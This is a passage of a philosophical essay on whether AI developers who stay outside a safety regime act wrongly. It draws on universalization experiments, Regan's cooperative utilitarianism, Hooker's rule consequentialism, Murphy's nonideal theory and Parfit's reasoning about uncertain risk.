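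Taken literally, the question "What if everyone did that?" condemns harmless choices such as becoming a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Most people don't want to be dentists, so the freedom to become one does no harm.

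They tested whether people reason this way, using a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook lets each of them catch many more fish. The lake can tolerate up to two people using the hook, but the fish will disappear if more than seven do. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version of the story, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it to protect the lake.

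In both versions, John's choice gives him more fish and does no harm. Yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable when the others weren't interested, compared with only 44 per cent when the others were tempted but held back. These figures exclude almost 400 of the 1,000 people recruited, who had failed questions about the story.

Levine and colleagues tested whether participants had inferred a rule against the hook from the others' restraint. They kept that restraint the same and changed only what the hook could do to the fish. In both versions, all the others avoided the hook because they were committed to traditional fishing. When widespread use would have destroyed the fish, 51 per cent of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 93 per cent when no amount of use would have harmed the fish.

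Participants also cared about people other than John. In another version, he ran a tour boat and would have lost nothing if the fish disappeared, but they still judged him more harshly when many of the fishermen wanted to do the same. A developer that could survive a disaster better than its rivals would probably get no more sympathy.

But only a minority clearly reasoned like this. When each participant judged several versions with different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always found John's choice acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where the lake would be ruined if everyone were free to use the hook. Levine and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same pattern in children aged 4 to 11. Of the children who heard two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answers in the expected direction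 and 11 changed them in the opposite direction.

These experiments describe how some people judge but can't establish that those people are right, and more than half of the participants saw nothing wrong with John's choice in any version. They do suggest why an exemption that every developer wants will cause more resentment than one that only one developer could use. If nine companies want to train a larger model but refrain, a tenth that trains one is like John among the tempted fishermen.

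It is also hard to imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to ignore a rule. *How do People Universalize?* uses the example of a queue. If everyone felt free to push in, each person would act on a guess about what the others, who were also guessing, were about to do. A world without safety limits is hard to imagine in the same way, since some developers would race and others might become more careful.

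### Cooperating with whoever is willing

Universalizing can lead people to choose wrongly when others won't cooperate. Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, looks for a moral theory that doesn't have this fault. He starts with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

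Act-utilitarianism tells each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both have obeyed it, since either of them pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to zero. So two act-utilitarians can end up with 6 when they could have had 10. If they both follow the rule that would be best for everyone to follow, they both push and get 10. But if Whiff follows that rule and Poof doesn't push, the value is zero.

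Regan wants a theory to be "adaptable". The people who follow it, however many there are, should always produce the best result that they can produce together, given what everyone else does. As the post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains, he proved that no traditional theory of this kind could meet that condition. His own theory asks each person to take five steps:

1. Be ready to cooperate with anyone else who is willing.
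2. Find out who is willing and understands the situation.
3. Work out what everyone else will do.
4. Identify the best plan for the willing group in those circumstances.
5. Carry out one's own part of that plan.

Suppose nine of the ten developers in the example are willing to hold back and one refuses. Their best plan is for eight to hold back and the ninth to do something more useful, because the total gain would fall from 68 to 64 if the ninth held back too. If only seven are willing, they would lose 28 by holding back and prevent nothing. They should try something else, such as persuading an eighth company or asking for a law. Regan quotes Colin Strang's example of a lifeboat that needs two people to launch it. A lone volunteer doesn't have to try to launch it and has done enough by offering to go.

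On this theory, a developer may be right to stay outside because too few others are willing to join, or because the willing group is already large enough and has agreed to leave it out. But the developer is wrong to stay outside merely because it would rather not help. The difference is whether it was ready to join if needed, which it can show by offering to join.

The second step is the hardest. If Whiff and Poof each mistakenly decide that the other is unwilling, neither pushes and they get only 6. Partly for this reason, Parfit regards Regan's whole project as misguided. He thinks it is simpler to say that when neither pushes, each has acted rightly but the two together have acted wrongly. It seems right that, in practice, two sensible people with identical aims would each expect the other to aim for 10, but developers have competing interests and may have good reason to doubt one another.

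### Rules that most people accept

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a version of rule consequentialism that judges an act by whether the best moral code would forbid it. The best code is the one that would do the most good on balance, with some extra weight for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people accepted it. He suggests 90 per cent as the level of acceptance, admitting that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. If we assumed that everyone accepted the code, we would have no reason to include rules for dealing with people who reject it.

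Hooker was writing about individuals, but his idea is useful for companies too. If each of the ten developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a safety rule, all ten will accept it only about 35 per cent of the time, but at least eight will accept it about 93 per cent of the time. If eight are enough to prevent the disaster, "hold back when seven others do" is a much better rule than "hold back when everyone else does". If a single careless developer can cause the disaster, neither rule will be enough, and the best code will need further rules for restraining that developer.

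Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that no single level of acceptance deserves this special status. A rule that works well at 90 per cent acceptance may be terrible at 60. He proposed judging rules by how they do on average across every level from zero to 100 per cent. Hooker can partly answer this objection because his code includes a rule to prevent disasters, which would override any rule that became dangerous when too many people ignored it.

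### Must the willing do more?

If some developers refuse to contribute, the others may have to decide whether to make up the difference. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that they don't have to. He thinks of the duty to help others as a shared project, in which one person's refusal doesn't oblige the rest to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part.

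In the shared safety tests example, each of the nine companies would then owe $9 million. Paying $10 million might be in their interest, but it would not be wrong for them to pay only $9 million. On Regan's theory, they should pay the extra million if that produces the best result.

In a common objection to Murphy, two people stand beside a pond where two children are drowning. One person walks away. The other saves one child and could easily save the second. It seems monstrous for her to stop because she has done her share. Murphy's view is more attractive when the extra burden is heavy and lasts for years, as it might for companies that fund all the safety research for a profitable rival.

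His principle covers only the duty to help, so it doesn't let a developer create more danger because another developer is doing so. A driver who keeps to the speed limit isn't doing a favour for drivers who speed, and their speeding doesn't entitle her to drive faster.

### Failing to help and creating danger

A company outside the safety regime that doesn't pay for shared tests fails to help, and its main obligation is to the companies that do pay. But a company that trains a dangerous model exposes billions of people to a risk that they never accepted and usually can't avoid. It would have a duty not to do this even if no other company had joined a safety regime.

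We can't require everyone's consent to every risk, because then nobody could drive a car. Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from roads, and everyone is subject to similar rules. A developer could argue that its models will bring medical advances to the same people they endanger. It would still have to show that these people get a fair share of the benefit and have some say in how much risk is acceptable. If each developer decides this alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

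The four kinds of outsider described at the start therefore deserve different judgements. A company that has stopped training frontier models creates none of this danger. It benefits from the members' restraint, but so do bakeries, and they aren't expected to pay for AI safety tests. It's more reasonable to divide the burden among the companies whose work makes the tests necessary.

A company that stays below the limit but pays nothing may still owe its rivals money, especially if it uses their research. This is a fairly minor wrong, and the company can put it right by paying.

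The outsider that trains past the limit while the others hold back commits the more serious wrong. It takes advantage of its rivals and exposes everyone to a risk that following the rules would have greatly reduced. Paying its rivals would settle their complaint about being taken advantage of, but not the complaint that everyone was exposed to the risk.

An outsider that achieves the same safety by other means endangers people no more than the members do. It may owe a share of any common costs, and it owes other people some evidence that it is as safe as it claims, since they bear the risk if it isn't.

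A member can also act wrongly while following the regime's rules. If the regime sets a dangerously high limit, a member that stays within it may treat the other members fairly but still wrong people outside the regime.

### Good reasons to refuse

On Rawls's account, a scheme creates a duty of fair play only if it is just. A country could reasonably refuse a treaty that gave two governments permanent control over its technology, and a company could refuse a rule that required it to help with unlawful surveillance. It can also be reasonable to refuse part of an agreement. For example, xAI's refusal to sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code was no reason to call the company careless about safety.

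Some rules mainly protect established companies. Suppose every developer has to buy a licence that costs $50 million a year. That is 0.25 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company has a legitimate complaint if its models pose little danger or if a cheaper test would work as well. Its complaint is weaker if its models are as dangerous as the larger company's, since it can't expect the public to accept a larger risk just because it has less money.

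A rule may also be useless because too few developers will follow it. If restraint works only when eight developers join, and only six others ever will, a seventh helps no one by signing. But a developer that opts out for this reason should have some evidence, beyond its own reluctance, that too few others will join. If the remaining developers all refuse because they expect one another to refuse, they may cause the rule to fail when it could have worked.

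If a rule is bad but the danger it addresses is real, a company that rejects the rule for any of these reasons still has to limit the danger in some other way. It can show good faith by saying what changes would lead it to join and by letting outsiders inspect the safeguards it prefers. A company that refuses every version of the rule and every inspection gives people little reason to believe that it objected only to the drafting.

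Refusals are hardest to judge when the developer sincerely doubts the danger. Parfit's draft separates what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe. A sincere belief doesn't justify an act if the belief is unreasonable, and even a reasonable doubt may still call for caution. Parfit imagines miners who are equally likely to be in either of two flooding shafts. Closing the first gate saves ten people if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third gate saves nine people wherever they are. We should close the third gate, even though we know that one of the others would save ten. A developer that can't tell whether its next model is dangerous may be in the same position. Slowing down could be the right choice even if full knowledge would show that the company should have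 either stopped completely or carried on at full speed.
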